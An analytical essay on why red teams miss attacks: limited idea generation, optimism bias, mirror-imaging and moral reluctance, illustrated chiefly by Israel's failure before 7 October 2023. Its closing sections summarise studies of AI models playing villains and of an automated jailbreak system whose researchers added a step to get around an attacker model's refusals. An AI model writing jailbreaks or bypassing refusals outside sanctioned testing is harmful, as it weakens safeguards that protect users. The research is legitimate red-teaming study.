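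People also differ a great deal in how many kinds of solution they think of. In another experiment, graduate students and undergraduates suggested ways to house a friend who had no money and was not allowed to work. On average, the graduate students found 5.0 of six categories of solution, and the undergraduates found 3.2. The graduate students also scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects. Gettys attributes their success to this ability rather than to expertise, because the graduate students did equally well on a problem about their own department and on one where they had no special knowledge. The evidence is only suggestive, because graduate students differ from undergraduates in other ways too.

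### From parking spaces to attackers

None of these experiments used red teamers or security staff. Most participants were students who worked alone for a session or two on problems they had no professional reason to care about. Red teamers have colleagues, reference books and several weeks, and they can walk around the building, so their list should be longer than a student's. The experiments also relied on raters' opinions to count the good ideas. Nobody tried the ideas out, and many attacks that seem good when described would fail in practice.

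The parking problem didn't involve an adversary either. The Oklahoma research came closest to including one in a study of a hostage crisis. In *The role of a decision maker's perspective*, Manning (1982) told participants that guerrillas had seized a French embassy in South America. Some participants played guerrillas, some played hostages and some played advisers to the French president. Each listed the five things the French government was most likely to do. The lists differed little by role overall, but everyone who played a guerrilla listed at least one military response, while some of the others listed none.

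In a second experiment, some of the students playing guerrillas read an account of what the French government wanted, while others tried to imagine its aims or read irrelevant facts about French geography. Again the lists differed only slightly. This evidence is weak, because students told to be guerrillas still have only a student's knowledge, but it suggests that assigning someone the enemy's role does not by itself produce the enemy's ideas.

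Real attackers rely on human memory too, so a burglar's list of attacks is probably as short as a tester's, and there might be no gap between a red team and a single, ordinary opponent. But a company has to withstand everyone who might attack it, and the combined ideas of attackers who work separately are like the pooled lists in the experiments. Suppose 7% of people would think of a particular attack, the same share that thought of the best parking idea. The chance that at least one member of a four-person team thinks of it is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. Among 50 attackers, it is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%.

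That calculation assumes people's ideas are independent. Four testers who trained together will have less than a 25% chance of finding the attack, and 50 thieves who learned from one another will have less than a 97% chance. The attackers' advantage also shrinks if few of them consider the target. Still, a red team can be as inventive as each attacker it represents and miss an attack that one of them is almost certain to find.

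### The unfamiliar and the improbable

A short list also makes the options missing from it seem less likely. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument in his foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the 1941 attack. Planners, he wrote, tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, and people take what looks strange to be improbable. They then see no need to consider it seriously, so it stays unfamiliar.

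Schelling called the result a "poverty of expectations", in which planners routinely worry about a few dangers that may be familiar but not especially likely. This describes Pearl Harbor better than a simple lack of ideas does. In March 1941, two American air commanders in Hawaii described a surprise dawn attack by Japanese carrier aircraft, but the defenders didn't base their actions on that possibility.

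The same question arises about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated them for the US government, listed four kinds of failure in its 2004 report, the first of them imagination. Yet the report describes officials and others who had imagined aircraft as weapons. In 1995 a man under arrest in the Philippines told investigators that he and the organiser of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. Planners at North America's air defence command considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon, but they dropped the idea early, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

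In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration described several ways Osama bin Laden's followers might hijack an aircraft, including a suicide hijacking. They judged a suicide hijacking unlikely, calling it an "option of last resort", because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of imprisoned extremists. The analysts had thought of the attack but misjudged what the attackers wanted from it.

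After any disaster, a search of the files will probably show that somebody mentioned the possibility. But the same files mentioned many other possibilities, and a sentence in one paper falls well short of a warning that anyone could act on. The Commission's more convincing criticism is that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not work out, from the enemy's point of view, how terrorists could use an aircraft as a weapon. If it had, the Commission argued, it could have seen that the main difficulty was finding somebody who was willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Intelligence agencies could then have looked for suspicious flight training.

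On this record, the fault lay more in judging how likely the attack was than in thinking of it, although the two are hard to separate. The idea continued to seem improbable partly because it stayed vague. A red team can break Schelling's circle with little effort by working out how an attack would go before deciding how likely it is. A tester who spent one morning finding out how quickly the cleaning firm hires people and how carefully it checks them would have a much better reason to keep or drop the idea.

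## Attacks thought of but judged unlikely

Once somebody suggests going in with the night cleaners, the testers at the head office must decide whether the idea is worth a week's work. They may drop it because the client feels sure that such thefts happen to other companies, because nobody on the team would take a cleaning job to steal a file, or because everyone assumes the thief has thought less about the building than they have. Psychologists, intelligence analysts and economists have mostly studied these mistakes separately. All three mistakes may have contributed to Israel's failure to foresee Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, even though Israel already had a copy of Hamas's plan.

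### Believing that it happens to others

In the standard experiment on optimism bias, Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), college students compared their chances of good and bad events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. The bias was stronger for misfortunes they thought they could control, and for those that brought to mind a typical victim unlike themselves.

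In a second experiment, some students listed the things that affected their own chances, and others read the lists. The readers became less optimistic, though some of the bias remained. Weinstein concluded that people notice their own precautions and forget that others take them too. A client that thinks its offices are unusually secure might therefore learn from reading how similar firms protect theirs.

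*Unrealistic Optimism on Information Security Management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) reports a survey of executives responsible for their organisations' information systems. The executives tended to think their own organisations were less at risk than others, and this optimism was associated with a belief that they could control the threats.

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues studied people who had an actual opponent. Each participant led an imaginary country in a dispute with another and could negotiate, arm or attack. Before playing, participants predicted how they would rank against everyone else in the experiment. On average they expected to do better than they did, and those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack.

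Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note*, argued that results like Weinstein's can appear even if nobody is biased. Suppose that 5 companies in 100 will lose records to a thief next year, and that every manager knows which ones. A researcher asks each manager to compare their company's risk with the average, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). Ninety-five managers answer −3 and five answer +3. The mean is (95 × −3 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism even though every answer is correct.

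Real managers have only partial knowledge of their own risks, but that can still produce a weaker version of the same result. The scale exaggerates the effect, because a manager whose risk is twenty times the average can't answer higher than +3. A small survey may also miss the few companies in serious danger. For common misfortunes, the same arithmetic makes people look too pessimistic, as some researchers had found.

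In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, including Weinstein, replied that the objection applies mainly to averages of comparative ratings. Researchers have also found optimism by comparing people's predictions with what later happened to them. The artefact also doesn't easily explain Weinstein's second experiment, because reading a list of other people's precautions doesn't make a misfortune rarer. But Harris and colleagues later ran experiments designed to avoid the artefact and found no evidence that people judge bad outcomes less likely because they dislike them.

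The objection applies to the survey of security executives. Serious breaches are probably concentrated in a minority of organisations, so most executives may have been right to call their risk below average. The objection applies less to the war games, because the players' ranks had to average out to the middle. A red team can't assume that a confident client is wrong, but it can ask what the client does that similar companies don't, and then test that.

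### Filling gaps with oneself

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, gave the usual account of mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts never know everything about how a foreign government thinks, and they fill the gaps by assuming it will act as their own would in the same position. In one of his examples, American intelligence had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed it, arguing that the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

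In Heuer's explanation, mirror-imaging comes from ignorance as much as from arrogance. Telling analysts to stop doing it doesn't help much, because they still don't know how the other side thinks and have to assume something. Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have no alternative, but thought nobody should put much confidence in the result. The testers who ranked the cleaning job near the bottom of their list had no information about what thieves will put up with. They could have marked the estimate as a guess, which would have shown the client what to find out.

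Israel's surprise in the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973 is a well-known example. In *7 October—The Unlearning of the Lessons of 1973*, Bar (2024), a former Israeli intelligence officer, writes that Israeli intelligence applied its own military logic to Egypt and concluded that Egypt would not attack until it had mobile air defences good enough to let it occupy most of the Sinai peninsula. But Egypt only wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold the bank and wait for a ceasefire, which would be enough to erase the humiliation of its 1967 defeat. Bar says the assessment ignored information about this aim.

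The political scientist Michael Handel found a more general version of the error. Countries that suffer surprise attacks have often been content with the status quo. They assumed that the adversary was also content and therefore had no reason to take a large risk. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) applies this finding to 2023.

### Assuming a less thoughtful opponent

An attacker may also defeat a defence by thinking one step further than the defender expected. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) described this reasoning mathematically in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players and chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. At every level above 0, players believe nobody else thinks as far ahead as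 they do.

The share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps that players think ahead. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 fits the results of many experimental games. With that average, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher.

In one game, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the other players to be level 0 and level 1 in their true proportions, which are 40% level 0 and 60% level 1. The level-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7.

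The level-2 player has still guessed too high. The average guess across all levels is about 33.5, which makes the winning number about 22.3. The level-2 player has ignored the 44% of players who think at least as far ahead.

A tester who assumes a less thoughtful opponent makes a similar mistake. Suppose the client posts a guard in the lobby because most intruders walk in that way. A tester imagining an intruder who hasn't thought about guards will report that the guard works, but a thief who expects a guard will never enter the lobby. To find that thief's attack, the tester has to assume the thief already knows about the guard and ask what the thief would do next.

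Reasoning through more steps doesn't always give a better guess. If all the players reasoned without limit and expected everyone else to do the same, they would all choose 0, the only number that equals two thirds of itself. But a guess of 0 usually loses among real players, and in this example it is further from the winning number than the level-2 guess.

The average of 1.5 also comes mostly from people playing unfamiliar games for small prizes. A thief who studies a target for months has probably thought further ahead about it than the average player does about a number, and Hamas had two years to study its target.

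### The plan that Israel already had

On 7 October 2023 several thousand Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into Israel at more than 100 places under cover of rocket fire. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Stein, 2024) recounts that in April 2022 Unit 8200, the signals branch of Israeli military intelligence, obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack. The plan, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall, gave no date but described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and guns along the border fence, and gunmen who would seize army posts and villages and take hostages.

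Israeli intelligence leaders judged that Hamas could not carry out its attack plan. Hanauer and Connell (2024) write in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, that Israeli officials derided the plan as aspirational. The officials expected any invasion from Gaza to involve only a few dozen fighters.

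Accounts differ on who knew about the plan. According to Stein, the officers briefed on it included the head of military intelligence and the commander of Unit 8200, but no report of it reached the defence minister or the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Bar writes that even Unit 8200's commander was unaware of it. *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, a Hebrew newspaper investigation by Bergman and Robovitch (2026), reports that Netanyahu did receive it.

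The officers who dismissed the plan believed that Hamas couldn't mount a large attack and had been afraid to try since its last war with Israel in May 2021. They thought it was afraid mainly because it had stayed out of two short rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza, in 2022 and 2023. Military intelligence then collected much less about the intentions of Hamas's field commanders, and left only three junior people in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. More staff didn't seem justified because an attack seemed unlikely, but having so few made Israel less likely to learn anything that would change its estimate.

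Confidence in the new border fence had a similar effect. When asked about a mass breach, the general in charge of the southern front replied that "there is no such scenario". In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen Hamas fighters had broken through an earlier fence. Apparently nobody tested the new one. Hanauer and Connell point out that analysts could have war-gamed Jericho Wall to see whether Hamas could carry it out. A red team rarely gets a better starting point than the adversary's own plan, and a war game would have cost very little.

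Some junior staff took the plan seriously. A sergeant in Unit 8200 compared it with Hamas's training and warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas was rehearsing it. A lieutenant colonel answered, "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Bar, the sergeant's superiors agreed on 28 September to discuss her findings after the holidays. Soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported unusual activity for months, but their superiors dismissed or ignored the reports.

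A false alarm in late September may have made the misjudgment worse. Officers on the southern front feared a limited raid around the Day of Atonement, and the army sent extra infantry to the border. When no raid came, some officers concluded that Hamas had seen the preparations and backed down, which strengthened their belief in deterrence. The army didn't send comparable reinforcements on the night before the real attack.

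### Five signs in one night

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that army investigators found at least five signs had reached military intelligence and the southern command that night. Officers had a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before without an attack. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *October 7*, using details the censor cleared later, that Hamas had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, its rocket and anti-tank units had moved, and its military chief had entered an emergency shelter.

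An officer who explains the signs one at a time can miss how strong they are as combined evidence. Suppose an attack is coming on one night in 1,000, and each sign is three times as likely on such a night as on an ordinary one. One sign raises the chance of an attack only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the chance to about 20%. But an officer who started by putting the chance at one in a million would put it at only about 0.02% after the same five signs.

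These figures are invented, and the real signs were not independent. A Hamas exercise could have produced several of them at once, and senior officers decided they were probably seeing one. They also considered a small kidnapping raid and sent a few special teams south. During the night the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, asked for a review of the intelligence that would question the assumption that Hamas didn't want war. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier such request from a senior leader about Gaza.

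Each of the three errors fits part of this record. Trust in an untested fence looks like optimism about one's own defences. The belief that Hamas cared more about Gaza's economy than about fighting looks like mirror-imaging. In The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* (2026), Halevi says the prevailing view was that Hamas wanted to show it could provide for Gaza's two million people, and that Hamas worked hard to encourage this view. Its leaders apparently anticipated how Israeli analysts would reason and staged conversations they knew Israel would intercept, and the analysts took these conversations at face value.

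But labels like these are easy to attach afterwards. Officers also had ordinary reasons to doubt the plan, since armed groups write many plans they never carry out and Hezbollah in Lebanon was a much stronger enemy. The evidence for a serious misjudgement is better for September 2023, when Israelis had already watched Hamas practise, than for April 2022.

### The devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence had a unit for this situation, set up after 1973 on the recommendation of the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is true". Bar writes that by 2023 it had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and had lost its relevance. Hanauer and Connell put its staff at one civilian and a few reservists.

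Its head still warned that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the dates. He sent out written notes on 21 and 26 September, made the same case in a speech at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated it the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence. Some accounts count only the two written warnings, while others count all four. Bar also mentions four documents, two from military intelligence and two from the security service Shin Bet, but these were broader warnings of war.

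The unit's head argued from Hamas's motives. Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Hamas could see both developments and had reason to disrupt them. An analyst who avoids mirror-imaging should reason this way, because the argument starts from what the adversary stands to lose if nothing changes.

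According to the published account, though, he did not predict a mass invasion or link his argument to Jericho Wall. A reader could have accepted that a confrontation was coming and still prepared for rockets. The sergeant warned about the plan and the training, but was a junior member of a different unit. No senior officer seems to have connected the motive with the plan.

The account also comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right. Even if the account is accurate, nobody outside the unit knows how many of the unit's earlier warnings were wrong. Commanders who hear a devil's advocate disagree every week may stop listening, and experiments suggest that devil's advocacy has other limits. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded leaders so committed to their view.

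Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 intelligence failure, told Milshtein in *50 years and one day* (2026) that many people in military intelligence had given warnings that year and that its chief had ignored them. In 2023, he said, most of the directorate was wrong. The unit created to prevent another such failure was working in an organisation with fewer dissenters than in 1973.

### An explanation from politics

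Stein accepts that officers explained away evidence and trusted technology too much. But she argues that psychology can show how beliefs become fixed without showing which ones will. In her account, that depends on the priorities of political leaders.

The government Netanyahu formed in December 2022 depended on two far-right parties whose main concern was Israeli settlement in the West Bank. A quiet Hamas in Gaza suited the coalition because it weakened the Palestinian Authority and made a Palestinian state less likely. Ministers therefore had little reason to question officers who told them that Hamas was deterred. Stein does not claim that ministers caused the officers to believe this.

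Her best evidence is how Netanyahu treated warnings he didn't want. The head of military intelligence's research division wrote to him in March and July 2023 that the conflict over the government's plan to weaken the courts was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to attack. Shin Bet's director warned him too. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and let it be known that he expected any future warnings to include detailed information. According to Bar, military intelligence briefed the cabinet only once under the new government, though it had previously done so almost every week.

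The 1973 war is a difficult case for this explanation. The prime minister, Golda Meir, and her defence minister questioned intelligence chiefs repeatedly in the days before it, yet the attack still surprised Israel. Stein replies that they had good reason to feel reassured. They knew of a secret listening system that was supposed to give certain warning, and the head of military intelligence didn't tell them he had ordered it switched off. Leaders' questions can fail when the answers are misleading, but a government that never asks gives up the chance that they will help.

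The timing also fits the political explanation poorly. The belief that Hamas was deterred dates from 2021, and Israel obtained Jericho Wall eight months before the coalition took office. Politics therefore seems to explain why nobody reopened the question in 2023 better than it explains why officers first dismissed the plan. It is also disputed whether Netanyahu saw the plan, and if ministers had never heard of it, they could not have challenged the officers' judgement.

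For a red team, the two explanations call for different remedies. Better reasoning might have helped an analyst who misread Hamas, but a more accurate estimate would not have helped much if its readers had reasons to prefer the old one. The head office has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the client saves a lot of money by using the cheapest cleaning firm in the city, its managers will want to hear that cleaners are not a serious risk.

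### Where the inquiries stand

Israel had still not set up a state commission of inquiry by late November 2026. Such a commission can summon witnesses, and the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members, an arrangement Netanyahu opposed. In July 2026 his coalition advanced a rival bill for a six-member committee, as Ettinger (2026) reported in *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*. The bill's opponents won a parliamentary majority in October's election.

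On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a state commission in a preliminary reading, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. The bill needs three more readings. The commission's five members would investigate events from August 2014 to January 2026 and would have to publish an interim report within a year of its establishment, according to The Straits Times's *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

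The army has investigated itself, but some of its commanders doubt the results. The outgoing head of Unit 8200 told fellow commanders in early 2025 that the investigation had overlooked root causes, as Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident*. A separate army team under a retired general was still examining the handling of Jericho Wall in July 2026, according to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew news report *How the Intelligence Failure Was Born* (2026). The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, whom the army holds personally responsible, has filed objections, according to Israel National News's *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026). Until a commission can question these people and read the original documents, much of the public record will consist of leaks and accounts from officials defending their own conduct.

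## Moral reluctance to think or act like an attacker

A red team with an accurate idea of what thieves will do may still leave out the cleaning job because it is nasty. The testers may be too decent to think of it, or may dismiss it so quickly that nobody discusses it. Or they may discuss it, agree that a thief would try it, and then find reasons not to do it themselves.

### Immoral acts that seem impossible

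Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, asked people recruited online which of 144 events were possible. The events were ways for characters in short stories to solve a problem. In an example from a blog post by Phillips (2017), Josh is driving to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. He might hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport to the airport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral) or sell his car for a ride (irrational).

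Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to think. Both groups judged ordinary acts, such as taking a taxi, to be possible. The hurried group was much more likely to call immoral acts impossible, and somewhat more likely to say the same of irrational ones. The cleaning job might seem both immoral and irrational to a hurried tester, since it involves weeks of lying and cleaning.

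Published summaries disagree about the size of the effect. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), people called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible when they had time to reflect and as many as half when they were hurried. In a summary for TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips puts the hurried figure at almost 40% and says that people who reflected "rarely" gave this answer. The hurried figures may be compatible, because Phillips seems to combine immoral acts with irrational ones, for which the effect was weaker. A quarter is harder to reconcile with "rarely", but both summaries describe a large difference between the two groups.

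A later study from Phillips's laboratory, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, repeated the experiment with 240 acts and found the same effect. In one of its stories, a mother discovers that the cake she is about to serve to her son's class contains nuts, and one immoral solution is to lie about it. A general tendency to say no when hurried can't explain the results, because hurried people were more willing than others to call physically impossible acts possible. Random answering could explain that, but it would also have made hurried people reject more taxis in the original experiment, and they didn't.

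A more serious difficulty is that immoral acts also tend to be rare. Another group rated the 240 acts and judged the immoral ones nearly as improbable as those the researchers had chosen for being improbable. Some participants may therefore have dismissed lying and stealing because they thought people seldom do them. A tester with that misconception could correct it by reading crime records, but the records might do less for a tester who finds the act unthinkable.

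Cushman told the Harvard Gazette that treating wrong acts as impossible may help people behave well, since an option that seems possible might become tempting. But the same habit would handicap someone whose job is to anticipate thieves.

### Whether time to reflect solves the problem

People who reflected accepted most of the immoral acts as possible, and a red team has weeks to think, so professional testers probably can imagine telling a lie. But the participants were given a list of acts, and none of them had to come up with the idea of sneaking onto a train. Reflection can lead a team to accept an idea it would otherwise have dismissed, but only if somebody has thought of it first.

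Phillips thinks the same mental shortcut determines which ideas people have. This fits the earlier research on how few options come to mind, but asking people to judge a prepared list doesn't test it directly. Researchers could do that by asking people to list everything Josh could do and counting the immoral answers.

People may also keep relying on their first impressions after they have had time to think. Phillips and Cushman compared hurried and considered answers about what is possible with judgements that depend on a person's alternatives, such as whether somebody was forced to do something. These judgements matched the hurried answers better. In the later study, even unhurried moral judgements were more closely related to hurried answers about possibility than to considered ones. A tester who would readily agree that a thief could lie to a cleaning firm may still assess the building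 as though no thief would.

How a team handles new ideas could matter more than how long it spends on them. Suppose that each of four testers, in line with the Harvard Gazette's figures, has a 50% chance of dismissing an immoral idea in a quick meeting and a 25% chance in a slow one. If the team drops every idea that any member dismisses, it loses 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of its immoral ideas in quick meetings and 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, in slow ones. If it keeps every idea that at least one member takes seriously, it loses only 0.5⁴, or 6%, in quick meetings and 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, in slow ones. This calculation assumes that testers react like online volunteers and don't influence one another, so the real difference is probably smaller.

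Red teamers might also find it easier to imagine wickedness in other people than in themselves, although the participants were already judging other people, and Phillips reports similar results when the question was what somebody "could", "might" or "may" do. But Josh and the mother are ordinary people with ordinary problems. The participants weren't asked what a car thief could do at the same intersection, and most people could probably easily imagine a thief stealing a car.

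The closest test so far is *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019), a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected data. In war it is permissible to kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If people's sense of what is possible follows the rules of the situation, killing a soldier should seem more possible in a war story than in a peacetime one. Watkins and Brandt found the same basic effect as Phillips and Cushman, and it varied with how immoral the act was, for example whether it was killing a person or torturing a child. But the war setting did not change the effect in the way they had expected.

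In three studies with about 1,600 participants in total, Watkins and Laham (2019) found that people think it more acceptable to sacrifice one life for five in war than in peace. The two projects asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. But telling testers to think like the enemy may change what they will approve of more than what first strikes them as possible. That would fit the Oklahoma experiment, in which students playing guerrillas produced much the same lists as everyone else.

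### Doing something that feels wrong

A tester who has thought of taking the cleaning job must still be willing to take it. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) measured how people's bodies respond to violent acts they know are harmless. They split 108 participants into three groups. One group hit an experimenter's shin, which was protected by a pipe, with a hammer; smashed his fake rubber hand with a rock; fired a replica gun in his face; drew a rubber knife across his throat; and struck a baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do these things, and the last group made similar movements without a victim, such as cutting a cardboard loaf of bread.

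Before each act, participants spent a minute thinking about it, and those who were going to perform it held the hammer, rock or gun. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels tighten, as they do under some kinds of stress. During that minute it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a violent act, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something innocuous. The difference was present even before the first act.

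Cushman and colleagues wanted to know why harming people is upsetting. People may feel sympathy for the victim, or they may find the act itself repellent because they associate it with pain. If sympathy were the only cause, watching should be as upsetting as acting, since the victim suffers equally in both cases. People who acted reacted more strongly than those who watched, which suggests that the act itself matters. In questionnaires, however, both groups reported feeling about equally bad.

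If a reluctant tester is worried about the cleaning crew's supervisor, the sponsor can promise that nobody will lose their job over the test. This promise might not help a tester who finds it repellent to lie to someone's face, because the participants with the rubber knife still reacted even though they knew nobody would get hurt. But that experiment was about violence, and people may react differently to deception.

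The experiment is also only weak evidence that reluctance stops people from acting. Participants could skip any act, but only one declined all of them. A tester can feel terrible about an attack and still carry it out properly, in which case the reluctance doesn't harm the red team's work.

People differ in how strongly they react. In another experiment, the same researchers measured participants' stress while they counted backwards in sevens, then asked whether they approved of pushing one passenger off an overloaded lifeboat to keep it from sinking. Among the 51 people with usable results, those whose blood vessels tightened more during the counting were less willing to approve. The correlation was −0.31, so physical reactivity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in approval, and the correlation disappeared when participants had to answer yes or no. A link this weak would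 be a poor basis for a sponsor to choose testers.

Cushman and colleagues add that acts that don't look or feel violent, such as signing an order for torture or pressing the button that releases a bomb, may provoke little aversion. Attacks on computers mostly consist of typing. If deception works the same way as violence, a tester would find it easier to send a fraudulent email to a thousand employees than to lie to one cleaner in person, even if the email did more harm. Red teams would then tend to neglect face-to-face attacks, though nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

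### Deceiving people who have not agreed to it

A tester's reluctance may also be good ethical judgement. The client agreed to the test, but the cleaning supervisor did not, and she would spend weeks training and trusting a colleague who was secretly writing a report on her work. A real thief can ignore this harm because it falls on other people.

If a tester sends staff a fake email that promises a bonus or threatens redundancy, more of them will probably open it than would open a dull notice about passwords. The test is more realistic because it exploits something they care about. But the staff will learn that their employer played a cruel trick on them, and people who resent the security department may become slower to report real attacks. The test could then leave the company less safe, even though it measured the weakness accurately.

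A sponsor can often avoid most of the deception by testing an attack in parts. If the cleaning firm's managers agree to help, they can tell the testers how quickly they hire and what checks they make. A cleaner who has volunteered can try to carry a marked file out with the rubbish. With the client's permission, a tester can visit at night to see whether the crew leaves the records room open. These tests don't show whether a stranger could keep up the lie for several weeks, so the final report should list that as an assumption, and a cautious client would assume that a patient thief could.

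The sponsor may write some limits on deception into the rules of engagement, where anyone can read them, but a tester's private reluctance to deceive goes unrecorded.

The laboratory studies make it plausible that moral reluctance lowers a red team's results, but no published study seems to have measured by how much. Professional testers have chosen a job that involves deceiving strangers, so they may be less squeamish than the students and online volunteers in those studies.

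A sponsor could roughly estimate how often moral reluctance holds testers back during an ordinary test. Beforehand, each tester would privately list possible attacks and rate how useful each would be to a real thief. Afterward, the sponsor would identify the highly rated attacks that testers had the time and permission to try but didn't. The sponsor could then interview the testers to find out how many of these attacks they had avoided because the attacks felt wrong. This method would miss any attack that nobody had listed.

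### AI models that play villains badly

Developers train AI models to be honest and considerate, which might make them poor substitutes for an attacker. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined a related skill by asking models to play fictional characters. Its test, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*.

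Each model received a description of the character and the scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. AI raters then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and gave each fault a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of all the faults, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that longer performances have more room for mistakes. If a character speaks four times and the rater finds one fault of severity 3 and one of severity 2, the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

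The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. By far the largest drop, 0.43, came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models' difficulties seem to begin with selfishness, and outright malice adds little. The whole difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, about what the formula deducts when a character's worst fault is one point more severe.

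Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. Models lost more marks on characters with negative traits, such as deceitfulness and selfishness, than on those with positive ones. Claude Opus 4.1, from a family they consider strongly safety-trained, ranked second in a general comparison of chatbots but 16th of 18 at playing villains. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to probe each other for weaknesses, but a version of the same model that reasons before it answers had them shout and make physical threats. It lost twice as many points as the model that was best at villains. An attacker played this way would be almost useless to a red team, because it would make open threats in situations where a real thief would use deception, such as applying for a cleaning job to get into the building.

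The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't compare the same model with and without safety training. Villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the collection the test came from. If they are as rare in training data, models may have had less practice with them. The results for individual traits also don't fit the explanation perfectly. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.74 for loyal characters and 3.33 for cruel ones, though only 23 were loyal.

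The scores also depend on AI judgement at every stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the characters their traits and moral levels, and it was also one of the models tested. The raters were AI models too. If they share the tested models' ideas about how villains behave, they could mark down a convincing villain or overlook the faults of an unconvincing one. Having people score a sample of the same performances would show how much this matters.

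Time to think made people more willing to see immoral acts as possible, but it did not help the models portray villains. Seven of the models could answer either immediately or after reasoning step by step, and their average score for villains was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may portray villains better. Portraying a villain is also a different skill from finding weaknesses, so a model that writes poor dialogue for a burglar might still identify ways to break into a building.

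### Attacker models that refuse the job

An AI model may also refuse to act as an attacker. *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) describes an automated system in which one model writes jailbreaks to test another. The attacking model refused to help with 16 of 400 harmful requests (4%), so the researchers had to add a preliminary step to get around the refusals. A developer could also use an attacking model without refusal training, but would have to guard it carefully because it would help a criminal as readily as a tester.

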